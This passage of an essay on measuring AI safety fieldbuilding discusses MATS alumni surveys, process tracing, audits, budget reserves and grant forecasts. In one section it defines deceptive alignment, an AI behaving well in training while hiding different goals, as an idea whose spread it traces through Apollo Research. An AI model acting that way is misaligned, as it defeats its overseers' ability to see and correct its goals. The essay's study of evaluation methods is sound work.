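The 60 per cent figure also lacks a comparison group. Suppose 60 of 100 AI safety researchers once attended a certain course. A reviewer could compare them with 100 people who were just as interested at the time but now do other work. If 60 of those people also attended, the course probably had little effect on who joined the field. If only 30 did, the odds of having attended are 3.5 times as high among the researchers, which would be decent evidence that the course helped, unless determined people were more likely to attend in the first place.

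After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 scholars what they would have done without it. In another survey, 78 per cent of the alumni who replied thought that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. However, "possibly" covers a wide range of probabilities, and fewer than half of the alumni replied.

In a further survey in the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni what they were doing now and how the programme had helped them, and got 123 responses. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). If the last three are grouped as endorsement or access, alumni gave them more than twice as often as skills. A programme that mainly helps its graduates get noticed might change who gets a job without increasing the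 amount of good work done.

Publication rates in the same survey show how much timing matters. In an earlier cohort, 83 per cent of the 12 respondents had published something since the programme, compared with 33 per cent of the 18 respondents in the newest cohort, who had had less time. The survey also lists 94 per cent of the newest cohort as working at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent as working at a leading AI company, so either the categories overlap heavily or the data contain errors.

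In an analysis of its own admissions, MATS (2026) recommends treating the alumni survey as an upper bound because successful graduates are more likely to reply. Applicants who narrowly missed a place could serve as a comparison group. They were probably not much weaker than those who narrowly got one, since the same analysis found that information from applications explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 other people on a waiting list. If 80 per cent of those with offers and 65 per cent of those on the waiting list later worked in AI safety, the gap of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 14. Data from one cohort could therefore reveal only a large effect, though combining several cohorts could reveal smaller ones. The comparison would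 still show little about the strongest fellows, who were never close to rejection and may account for much of the programme's value.

Other organisations have published less. BlueDot Impact, the training organisation, has advertised that a quarter of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but the audit of 17 talent programmes mentioned earlier found no definition of an impactful role and no method behind the figure. 80,000 Hours has looked at employers as well as candidates, and reported 15 placements in which an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. The employer's alternatives matter because a new hire adds less to the field if the organisation would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

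How organisers distribute a survey also affects whose influence shows up. In 2021, AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, spread a survey as widely as it could. One of the people behind it estimated from the timing of responses that half came from the audience of Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, according to a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. The survey was about what people needed, but if it had asked what influenced them, many would surely have named Miles.

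### Following one idea

Surveys can cover hundreds of people, but they rarely show how an influence worked. An evaluator can study that by following one case closely. One method is contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne proposed in 2001. The evaluator examines whether a programme contributed to a result, instead of looking for a single cause. She first writes down the steps by which the programme is supposed to lead to the result. Then she checks whether each step happened, considers what else could explain the result and gathers more evidence where the account is weakest. She can reasonably conclude that the programme contributed if its staff did what they planned, the expected steps followed and other influences can't explain the result on their own.

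One idea that has spread in AI safety is that developers should test their models for deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training while hiding different goals. Researchers had described the danger by 2019. Marius Hobbhahn later founded Apollo Research to test for it, and OpenAI published some of Apollo's findings when it released its o1 model in 2024. How much did MATS contribute to the spread of this idea?

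Asya outlines Hobbhahn's career, using a summary that the AI model Claude made of his own account. In 2015, in his first week at university, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI. He then studied machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let him start safety research part-time in 2022, alongside a PhD. He put the PhD on hold and joined MATS in early 2023. He came to see deceptive alignment as the most serious danger, noticed that nobody was building tests for it, and founded Apollo.

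The steps fit the way MATS is supposed to work, and they happened in the right order. But there were many other influences. Hobbhahn had been preparing for this work for more than seven years and already had a grant. On this evidence, MATS could have given him the idea, or the confidence or contacts to act on it, or he could simply have been at MATS when he had the idea.

Process tracing, a method from political science, helps evaluators choose between such explanations. The evaluator asks how likely a piece of evidence would be if a claim were true, and how likely if it were false. In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test. The table applies them to the claim that Apollo would not exist without MATS. The probabilities are invented, and the evaluator starts 50 per cent confident.

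| Test | Example of evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Other MATS fellows also founded organisations | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | Hobbhahn had no plan for Apollo before MATS | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | A note written during MATS in which he drops another plan because of a discussion there | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
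| Doubly decisive | A full diary that traces the plan to the programme | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

A claim of influence that fails a hoop test can be rejected, but passing the test is only weak support. Smoking-gun evidence, such as a note crediting the influence, is nearly conclusive, but its absence is weak evidence against the claim because most people don't write such notes. These tests are useful for diffuse effects because an evaluator can rule out a false claim without a perfect record.

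Hobbhahn's story seems to pass the hoop test, because he settled on the plan after joining MATS, but a short summary of someone's recollections can't rule out an earlier plan. He has also said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. This remark may fall short of a smoking gun, because MATS published it in a report on its own impact and grateful founders may be generous with credit. If he had an 80 per cent chance of saying this if it were true and a 40 per cent chance if it weren't, the remark would raise the evaluator's confidence from 50 to 67 per cent.

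Even a diary wouldn't show whether another group would soon have built similar tests. To find out, an evaluator would have to ask other researchers what they were planning in 2023, and many of them may never have written their plans down. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* because many opinions in the field likewise exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations.

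Evaluators are also likely to choose organisations like Apollo for this kind of study because those organisations succeeded. To estimate what a programme usually achieves, evaluators would have to trace a random sample of its fellows, including any who went back to their old jobs.

### When influence becomes the target

Organisations already use measures of influence to argue for their own work. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the 2023 survey as evidence that fieldbuilding is effective. One in five respondents had named 80,000 Hours, which Coefficient Giving funds. The figure is fair evidence that people in the field credit fieldbuilding, but organisations that benefit from a good result also have reason to repeat it.

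If funders renewed programmes based on how many people named them, organisers could raise their scores without influencing anyone more. They might remind former participants of the programme just before each survey, or turn informal conversations into a branded mentoring scheme. The share of listings that credit the community in general would fall from 11 per cent, and the movement would appear more effective even though its members had only become more likely to credit programmes by name.

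Funding decisions based on one survey can also bias the results of the next. In 2020, groups at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the impact credited to all local and student groups. A funder who then moved money to those four would probably find more of their graduates in the next survey, even if groups elsewhere would have used the money better.

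Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each metric and kept the respondents' weights private. Its staff worried that readers would judge low-scoring organisations too harshly. Secrecy also makes a measure harder to game, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the weights were sensible.

Process tracing has the same weakness. A spontaneous note crediting a course is strong evidence that the course changed the writer's plans, because few people would write one otherwise. If organisers learn that funders look for such notes, they may ask every participant to write one on the last day. Perhaps 90 per cent of those whose plans had changed would then do so, and so might 60 per cent of the rest. An evaluator who was 50 per cent confident that the course had changed a participant's plans would then be only 60 per cent confident after reading a note, instead of 94 per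 cent.

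## What funders and researchers can do to correct the distortion

Interviewing former fellows and tracing how ideas spread can reveal some of the impact that a quick review misses, but these methods take too long to use for every grant, and organisers can learn to game them. Funders can also change how they use the scores they already have, though each way of doing this has a drawback, and some could make their grants worse.

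### Adjusting scores

The simplest correction is to raise the scores of work that evaluations undercount. How far to raise them depends on the capture rate, the share of the work's value that the evaluation counted. A funder that doesn't know this rate can still work out how low it would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a technique is worth 10, and a training programme that cost the same scores 3. The programme is worth more only if the evaluation captured less than 30 per cent of its value. Staff may find it easier to agree on whether that is plausible than on an exact rate.

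Coefficient Giving's staff make a similar adjustment when they compare their own grants in global health and related areas with those that GiveWell recommends. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains that the two organisations estimate value differently, so they compared their methods on a sample of each other's grants in 2022 and again in 2025. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's estimates for GiveWell's grants, which mostly pay for well-tested services, were 1.11 times GiveWell's estimates. For Coefficient Giving's grants, which include many bets on policy and research, the ratio was about 3, up from 1.27 in 2022. The staff gave both teams' views equal weight and raised the overall "fudge factor" they use to convert between the estimates from 1.18 to 1.6.

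If two careful teams can disagree threefold about the same grants, nobody should put much trust in a single multiplier for hard-to-measure work. Choosing a figure between their estimates is only a compromise, and both teams could have missed the same effects. The staff also decided to be slightly more generous to GiveWell than their calculations suggested, because they guessed they were mildly biased towards their own work. An AI safety funder could rate training more generously for a similar reason, but it should set one adjustment for the whole category before it sees the applications, so that staff can't change it to suit a favourite grant.

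### Auditing a random sample

A funder can learn something about its capture rate by picking a few past grants at random and investigating them thoroughly. Suppose quick reviews of 20 training programmes gave an average score of 2, and in-depth audits of the same programmes gave an average of 6. The funder could then triple the scores of similar programmes that it hadn't audited. The adjusted scores would still leave out any impact the auditors missed.

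Medical research has a good model for correcting this distortion. In *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research*, Wooding, Hanney and colleagues (2014) started from 1,347 grants that funders in Australia, Canada and the UK had awarded between 1989 and 1993, at least 14 years before the assessment. They sent the lead researchers a short survey about the grants' results, then grouped the grants by country, size, type of research and apparent impact. They chose grants at random within each group, so that those with little apparent impact had a fair chance of selection.

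This produced 29 case studies. For each, the team interviewed the lead researcher and often colleagues, competitors or people who had used the work. They also analysed citations and asked outside experts to check the account. A panel of nine rated five kinds of impact from 0 to 9, spent two days discussing their disagreements and then rated everything again.

All 29 projects had led to publications, 23 had informed policies or products, and 19 had contributed to better health or health care. The ratings for publications did not correlate with the ratings for effects outside academia, though 29 projects are too few to rule out a modest correlation. Still, a funder that scored these grants by their papers would have learned little about which ones helped patients.

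Even this sample wasn't fully random. The team could choose only among researchers who had answered the survey, and 6 of the first 28 they chose declined, perhaps because they had less to report. Small samples also tend to miss rare successes. If one grant in 100 produces most of the value, a random sample of 29 has a one in four chance of including it. A funder that relies on rare successes would therefore need to audit every apparent success as well as a random sample of the other grants.

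Audits of this kind are also too slow for someone who expects transformative AI by 2035. The method, which RAND Europe has also used for arthritis and mental health research, traces work done 10 to 25 years earlier, according to RAND's *Lessons from Three Retrosight Studies Suggest Taking a 'DECISIVE' Approach*.

GiveWell's staff review grants sooner, typically after two or three years. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers two programmes in Nigeria. GiveWell had expected a $17 million grant for vaccination incentives to prevent about 4,300 deaths, but now estimates 7,900, mainly because the cost per child was half what it had predicted. Its estimate for a grant for vitamin A supplements fell from 2,200 deaths prevented to 450, because new data suggested fewer children were deficient than expected and more would have received supplements anyway.

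Audits of past grants can also contain errors. Twelve days after publishing these results, GiveWell discovered an error in its analysis of the vaccination programme. Correcting it raised the estimated number of deaths prevented by all of GiveWell's funding of that programme from about 27,000 to about 45,000. GiveWell had also chosen the two grants partly for their size and importance, so their results are weak evidence of how its typical grant turns out.

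In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Adam Salisbury describes a review of a grant to advise the Tanzanian government on supplying health facilities with amoxicillin, which treats pneumonia. Availability rose from about 50 per cent in 2017 to 90 per cent in 2022, but the government had wanted to increase it anyway, so Salisbury also looked at medicines that the programme hadn't targeted. Their availability had risen more slowly, which is some evidence that the advisers made a difference.

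He then went to Tanzania and asked officials what the advisers had done. They told him the advisers had rebuilt the government's method for predicting demand for amoxicillin, then helped with similar forecasts for bed nets and HIV drugs. A reviewer who checked only the supply of amoxicillin would have missed this second benefit. AI safety funders could learn a lot by visiting the offices where former fellows work and asking similar questions.

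Audits mainly require staff time. GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) confirms that its staff still evaluate only a subset of completed grants, even though the research team has grown. AI tools may reduce the time needed. GiveWell's researchers used them to process interviews about malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo, though they had to check the related statistical work carefully.

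### Reserving a share of the budget

A funder can also set aside part of its budget for diffuse work, which protects it against biased scores even if it doesn't know how biased they are. Suppose it has $10 million to divide between traceable and diffuse work, and spending $x$ million on either kind yields $k\sqrt{x}$ units of value, where $k$ is higher for more productive work. The square root means that each extra million achieves less than the one before.

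According to the scores, $k$ is 8 for traceable work and 2 for diffuse work. The funder gets the most apparent value when the last dollar achieves the same in both places, which happens when

$$\frac{8}{2\sqrt{x_1}}=\frac{2}{2\sqrt{x_2}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{x_1}{x_2}=\left(\frac{8}{2}\right)^2=16$$

where $x_1$ is spending on traceable work and $x_2$ is spending on diffuse work. The funder therefore gives $9.4 million, or 94 per cent, to traceable work. The table shows the total value of this split and of three larger reserves, depending on the true values of $k$.

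| Share for diffuse work | Scores are right (8 and 2) | Both kinds are equally good (10 and 10) | Diffuse work is worthless (8 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (follow the scores) | 26.1 | 38.4 | 24.5 |
| 20% | 25.5 | 42.4 | 22.6 |
| 30% | 24.6 | 43.8 | 21.2 |
| 50% | 22.4 | 44.7 | 17.9 |

If both kinds of work are equally good, following the scores produces 38.4 units, 14 per cent less than the best possible 44.7. A 30 per cent reserve raises the total to 43.8. If the scores are right, the same reserve lowers the total by only about 6 per cent. A funder weighing these two possibilities should prefer the reserve if it thinks the chance that both kinds are equally good is above about 21 per cent. That threshold rises to about 38 per cent if the second possibility is instead that diffuse work is worthless.

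The reserve appears to sacrifice little impact because the example assumes that returns fall quickly. If every million achieved as much as the last, a 30 per cent reserve would gain nothing when both kinds of work were equally good, and would reduce impact by 23 per cent if the scores were right. The example also assumes that returns fall at the same rate for both kinds of work, that neither kind helps the other, and that staff can pick good diffuse projects as reliably as good techniques.

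The example also leaves out other funders. A foundation that gives $10 million a year to AI safety should consider how the whole field divides its money, because Coefficient Giving may already be funding most of the good training programmes. If so, an extra $3 million would do less than the example suggests.

A reserve can also fail. Organisers with weak programmes will apply for money that doesn't require visible results, and staff who have to spend it by December may fund those programmes. The funder can reduce this risk by letting staff carry unspent money over to the next year. Staff could also quietly use the reserve for projects they already liked, such as a course whose main product is published papers.

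Coefficient Giving mostly funds riskier work, but its support for GiveWell puts a little over a tenth of its giving into well-tested charities. This resembles a reserve in the other direction. One of the two staff members who explained the latest commitment saw some additional value in supporting safer work alongside the risky grants, while the other thought that comparing expected returns already covered the benefits. The second view makes sense for a funder whose estimates properly allow for their own errors, but a funder that suspects a bias it can't measure has more reason to want a reserve.

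### Judging organisations and whole portfolios

Teles and Schmitt doubt that anyone can say why a particular law passed, so they advise funders to spread their grants across many organisations, strategies and even issues. Funders should then judge the return on all their grants together, over the longest period they can manage. A funder that can't wait long enough to see whether a law survives should at least ask whether the advocates have a plan to protect it.

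Teles and Schmitt give the example of MoveOn, an American campaigning organisation founded in 1998. For years people were sceptical of its approach of asking members for small, repeated actions, because successful groups had usually organised their members differently. It later became one of the country's most effective advocacy groups. Teles and Schmitt think failing to fund an unusual strategy that turns out to fit the moment is as big a loss as funding one that fails.

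Teles and Schmitt also suggest that funders evaluate advocates instead of individual acts of advocacy. A funder would ask whether an organisation attracts talented people, notices when circumstances change and adapts. They praise conservative foundations whose staff spent much of their time reading what their grantees wrote instead of asking for metrics and long reports. Someone assessing an AI safety fellowship this way might sit in on seminars, read the fellows' drafts and find out what the organisers changed after a bad year.

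Assessing many grants together reduces the effect of luck, but it takes a lot of grants. Suppose 10 per cent of a good grantmaker's grants succeed, compared with 5 per cent of a poor one's. After ten grants, the good grantmaker has a 35 per cent chance of having no successes, and the poor one has a 60 per cent chance. After 50 grants, those chances fall to about 0.5 per cent and 8 per cent, so a record with no successes would be much stronger evidence of poor grantmaking. However, a larger portfolio doesn't raise a low capture rate.

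Judging a portfolio also requires a list of all its grants, including the failures. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford offered $1,500 to anyone who could find out whether big foundations' greatest successes justified everything they had spent. One plan was to add up the successes of the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000 and divide by their total spending. A later plan was to have two people rank 40 grants without knowing who had made them. In August 2017 Hurford reported that the project wasn't feasible in its current form, because most foundations had no public digital records and the records that did exist usually started after 2000. AI safety funders could make such a study possible by publishing complete records of their grants, which Coefficient Giving doesn't yet do.

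### Objective evidence about advocacy

Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, evaluators representing the Walton Family Foundation, disagreed with Teles and Schmitt. Their reply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, *Advocacy Isn't Soft*, argues that funders can assess advocacy with evidence that anyone can verify. Its main example is the New Teacher Project, a nonprofit whose 2009 report criticised schools for rating nearly all teachers the same. The US education secretary soon cited the report in a speech.

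The foundation had no formal system for judging advocacy at the time, but it developed one over two further grants. Grantees now begin by explaining how their activities should lead to the results they want. For each result, they specify who will achieve it, what will change, when, by how much, and how anyone will know. For the New Teacher Project's next report, the measures were media coverage and downloads. Grantees can amend their goals along the way and describe the circumstances in words, but the foundation uses these descriptions only to help interpret the results.

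Agreeing on measures beforehand makes it harder for a grantee to claim credit for whatever happens later. But speeches, news coverage and downloads are traceable proxies that don't show whether a school treated its teachers differently. The secretary might already have been planning the same reforms. If the nonprofit's staff had instead persuaded his advisers in private, they would have had much less to report. Objective evidence can show whether the early steps in an advocate's plan happened, but someone still has to judge whether those steps mattered.

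In another reply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Nathan Huttner, Jason Blau and Ivan Barkhorn suggest a way to make that judgement more systematically. They rate nine conditions for a successful campaign on a scale from 1 to 5, including good timing, a workable solution and powerful supporters inside government. They use the ratings to estimate the chances that an idea will reach the political agenda, that politicians will adopt it and that officials will carry it out. They then multiply the three chances together.

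If the chances are 80, 50 and 75 per cent, the campaign has a 30 per cent chance of success. A grant that would raise the chance of adoption from 50 to 70 per cent would raise the overall chance to 42 per cent, a contribution of 12 percentage points. If the policy is worth 100 units, the grant is worth 12, whether or not the campaign succeeds. The leaders of a campaign to limit oil shale leasing in the western United States used this method and estimated that their involvement had raised its chances from about one in five to one in two.

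This avoids giving several groups full credit for the same law, and it credits good bets that fail. But the ratings are opinions, often the campaigners' own. Huttner and his colleagues acknowledge large margins of error, and they don't report whether campaigns with higher estimates succeeded more often. They see the method as a supplement to expert judgement. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that experts develop reliable intuition only through long practice in predictable environments, and politics is rarely predictable.

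Teles and Schmitt made a related criticism of formal methods when professional evaluators objected to their article. They pointed out in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that one published planning tool lists 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts from which an evaluator can choose at will. They think evaluators should admit that this choice is a matter of judgement. A completed form should therefore not be treated as a measurement, though it does leave a record that someone else can check.

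### Favouritism

Funders who rely on trusted people instead of scores may mainly fund people they know. Teles and Schmitt warn that although an organisation's peers often know best whether its work is good, leaders with close personal ties tend to praise each other too much, and those competing for money may be too harsh. Rejected applicants outside the funder's network also can't tell whether the funder saw a weakness in their project or had never heard of them.

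In a study led by Azoulay, scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did well with long-term, flexible funding, but this doesn't settle whether trusting researchers in this way would work more widely. A critic on the blog Nintil suspects that the reported effect is too large to be true. The critic also notes that the institute funds a narrow elite and that Azoulay himself is unsure how well such funding would scale. AI safety funders who copied the approach might mostly choose people who were already well known.

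Some safeguards take little effort. Staff can stay out of decisions about their friends, write down their reasons before a vote and have someone who doesn't know the applicant read the proposal. A funder can also check for favouritism afterwards by comparing the results of grants it only just approved. If staff hold acquaintances to a lower standard, the acquaintances in this group should do worse on average than the strangers. Someone who doesn't know which grantees were acquaintances should judge the results. The test won't reveal much with a handful of grants, and it doesn't account for strangers who never applied because they assumed they had no chance.

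### Recording forecasts before a grant

Grantmakers who write down what they expect from a grant can't later pretend they expected something else, and the record can protect slow work. If a grantmaker wrote at the start that a fellowship had only a 20 per cent chance of producing visible results within two years, a colleague who finds none after two years has little reason to call it a failure.

Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 such forecasts by March 2022, and had scored 743 of them as true or false. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, measured their accuracy with the Brier score,

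$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a grantmaker gave to event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217, which is slightly better than that. Their probabilities were mostly about right on average, but events that they thought at least 90 per cent likely happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight of those, so this could partly be bad luck.

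Most of the forecasts took only seconds or minutes to make. Forecasts can also cover outcomes that can't be counted. One grantmaker gave a 75 per cent chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. Someone funding a fellowship could forecast whether fellows will tell an interviewer that it changed their research plans. Some forecasts, such as whether the funder will want to renew a grant, are less useful for this purpose because they are mostly about the funder.

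Forecasting can also make legibility bias worse by drawing attention to whatever staff can check soon. About half of Open Philanthropy's forecasts covered two years or less, and only 13 per cent covered four years or more. A funder could ask for at least one long-range forecast with each grant and at least one about influence on people. It should also have someone other than the forecaster score them. At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a forecast usually scored it too, often while preparing to recommend a renewal that a good result would have supported.

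GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports results for 198 of the 660 forecasts that GiveWell staff made between 2021 and 2023. Staff were slightly too optimistic about events they considered likely and slightly too pessimistic about those they considered unlikely. They couldn't check some forecasts when they came due, because those forecasts were about later GiveWell analyses that staff hadn't finished. Funders would likewise be unable to check a forecast about a fellowship's influence if nobody had set aside money to interview the fellows.

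Early signs are useful only if they predict later success. Suppose a funder interviews fellows six months after each course and finds that some have changed their research plans. It won't know whether those changes matter until it has followed several groups for a few years. Until then, it should treat early signs, good or bad, with caution and keep watching.

### Separating learning from renewal

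Grantees have good reason to hide their failures if an evaluation will determine whether they keep their funding. Researchers will try new directions only if they believe nobody will punish them for failing in the short term, as Azoulay told MIT News. A funder could therefore employ an evaluator who speaks to grantees in confidence and passes on general lessons, while other staff decide on renewals without seeing the evaluator's notes.

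Complete separation would be expensive, however. GiveWell funded a charity that installs chlorine dispensers beside water sources in several African countries, and expected about half the people nearby to use them. A separate study in Kenya found much less chlorine in the water than the charity's monitoring had, and further checks led GiveWell to conclude that only about a sixth of people were treating their water. Julie Faller of GiveWell thinks the monitoring was wrong mainly because the charity's teams had departed from the rules for choosing households and interpreting tests. Small errors can compound, since four that each inflate a result by 30 per cent will together nearly triple it. A funder that ignored the lower estimate when renewing the grant would be wasting money.

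Donors may also object if evaluators withhold their findings from the people who spend the money. GiveWell conducts and publishes its reviews for accountability as well as learning, and uses them in later funding decisions.

Funders can compromise by telling grantees in advance which findings will affect renewal. Fraud, serious harm and failure to do the promised work would count against them, but an honest experiment that failed would not. Funders can also treat admitted problems as a good sign. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, distrusts reports that everything went perfectly, because things don't go perfectly in practice. This arrangement depends on trust, though, and grantees will stop admitting failures if they notice that people who admitted them lost their funding.

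If scores have to affect renewal, funders can make them harder to game. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses keeping measures secret, choosing them at random, combining several, and deciding on them only after people have done the work. For example, a funder could publish ten possible checks on a fellowship and pick three at random at the end of the year. The organiser would then gain less by concentrating on job placements.

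These methods also have drawbacks. People who don't know how a funder will judge them can't learn what it wants, and may think the process unfair. They may also suspect the funder of picking measures afterwards to justify a decision it had already made, so there is reason to hold the draw in public. Drawing lots also doesn't help to credit effects that all ten checks would miss.

### What researchers can do

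Researchers can make the same mistake as funders when they judge their own work. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor who sorted impact into three grades of legibility described how someone who wants to do good can see no sign that her work is helping and decide that it isn't. She may then work harder, still see no sign, and eventually burn out or give up.

If this happens often, it would add to the distortion, because people doing diffuse work would leave before funders could undervalue their work. The evidence is anecdotal, drawn from the contributor's conversations, personal experience and popular blog series about guilt. The contributor could say only that at least one person had left for this reason. Some who left may have been right to do so. The contributor doubted that most were, having known people who recovered and went on to do visibly useful work, but those people may not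 be typical of those who left.

A researcher can protect herself by deciding at the start when she expects to see results and what would make her stop. Without such a rule, she could keep any project going forever by saying it's too early to tell. Suppose she is developing a theory of how AI systems form goals, and expects it to take three years to be useful to anyone. A lack of citations after one year should hardly affect her decision to continue. But if three colleagues study the theory closely and all find the same flaw, she should take that seriously at any stage.

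A researcher can also keep a record of who uses her ideas. When an engineer mentions that a conversation changed how he tests a model, she can note the date, what he had been planning, what he did instead and whether he thinks he would have made the change anyway. This takes a few minutes, and a note made that week will be more reliable than an answer to a survey five years later. She should also record the times when someone tried her idea and dropped it, so that the record doesn't show only successes. Some people won't want their names passed to a funder, so she should ask them before sharing the record.

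Making work easier to understand is worthwhile as long as it doesn't change the work's purpose. A theorist can add a plain summary, a small worked example or a list of people who might need the result. But if she drops her question for one that makes a better demonstration, she has changed the work to suit the score. One test is whether she would still have chosen the project if nobody outside her field would ever read about it.

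Thinking about users may improve the research as well as its presentation. Wooding and colleagues found that projects whose researchers had dealt with practitioners and the public tended to have more impact inside and outside academia. Clinical researchers who had thought through how their findings might reach patients also had more impact outside academia. With 29 cases, it is hard to know whether these habits caused the impact or whether promising projects attracted more interest from practitioners.

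Finally, researchers can record other people's influence in more detail. Manheim observes that academics get less reward for datasets and software than these deserve, partly because they are harder to cite. Conversations and teaching are even harder to cite. An evaluator can learn almost nothing from an acknowledgement that thanks a colleague "for helpful discussions". A researcher could instead write that the colleague talked her out of a flawed experiment, or that a particular course introduced her to the problem. She should do this only when it is true, since routine thanks would soon be as uninformative as routine citations.

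Telling people directly that their work made an impression also helps, even if no evaluator hears of it. In the discussion under the Forum contributor's post, one reader told a commenter that his comment had left an impression. The commenter thanked the reader and said this made him think slightly better of leaving such comments.
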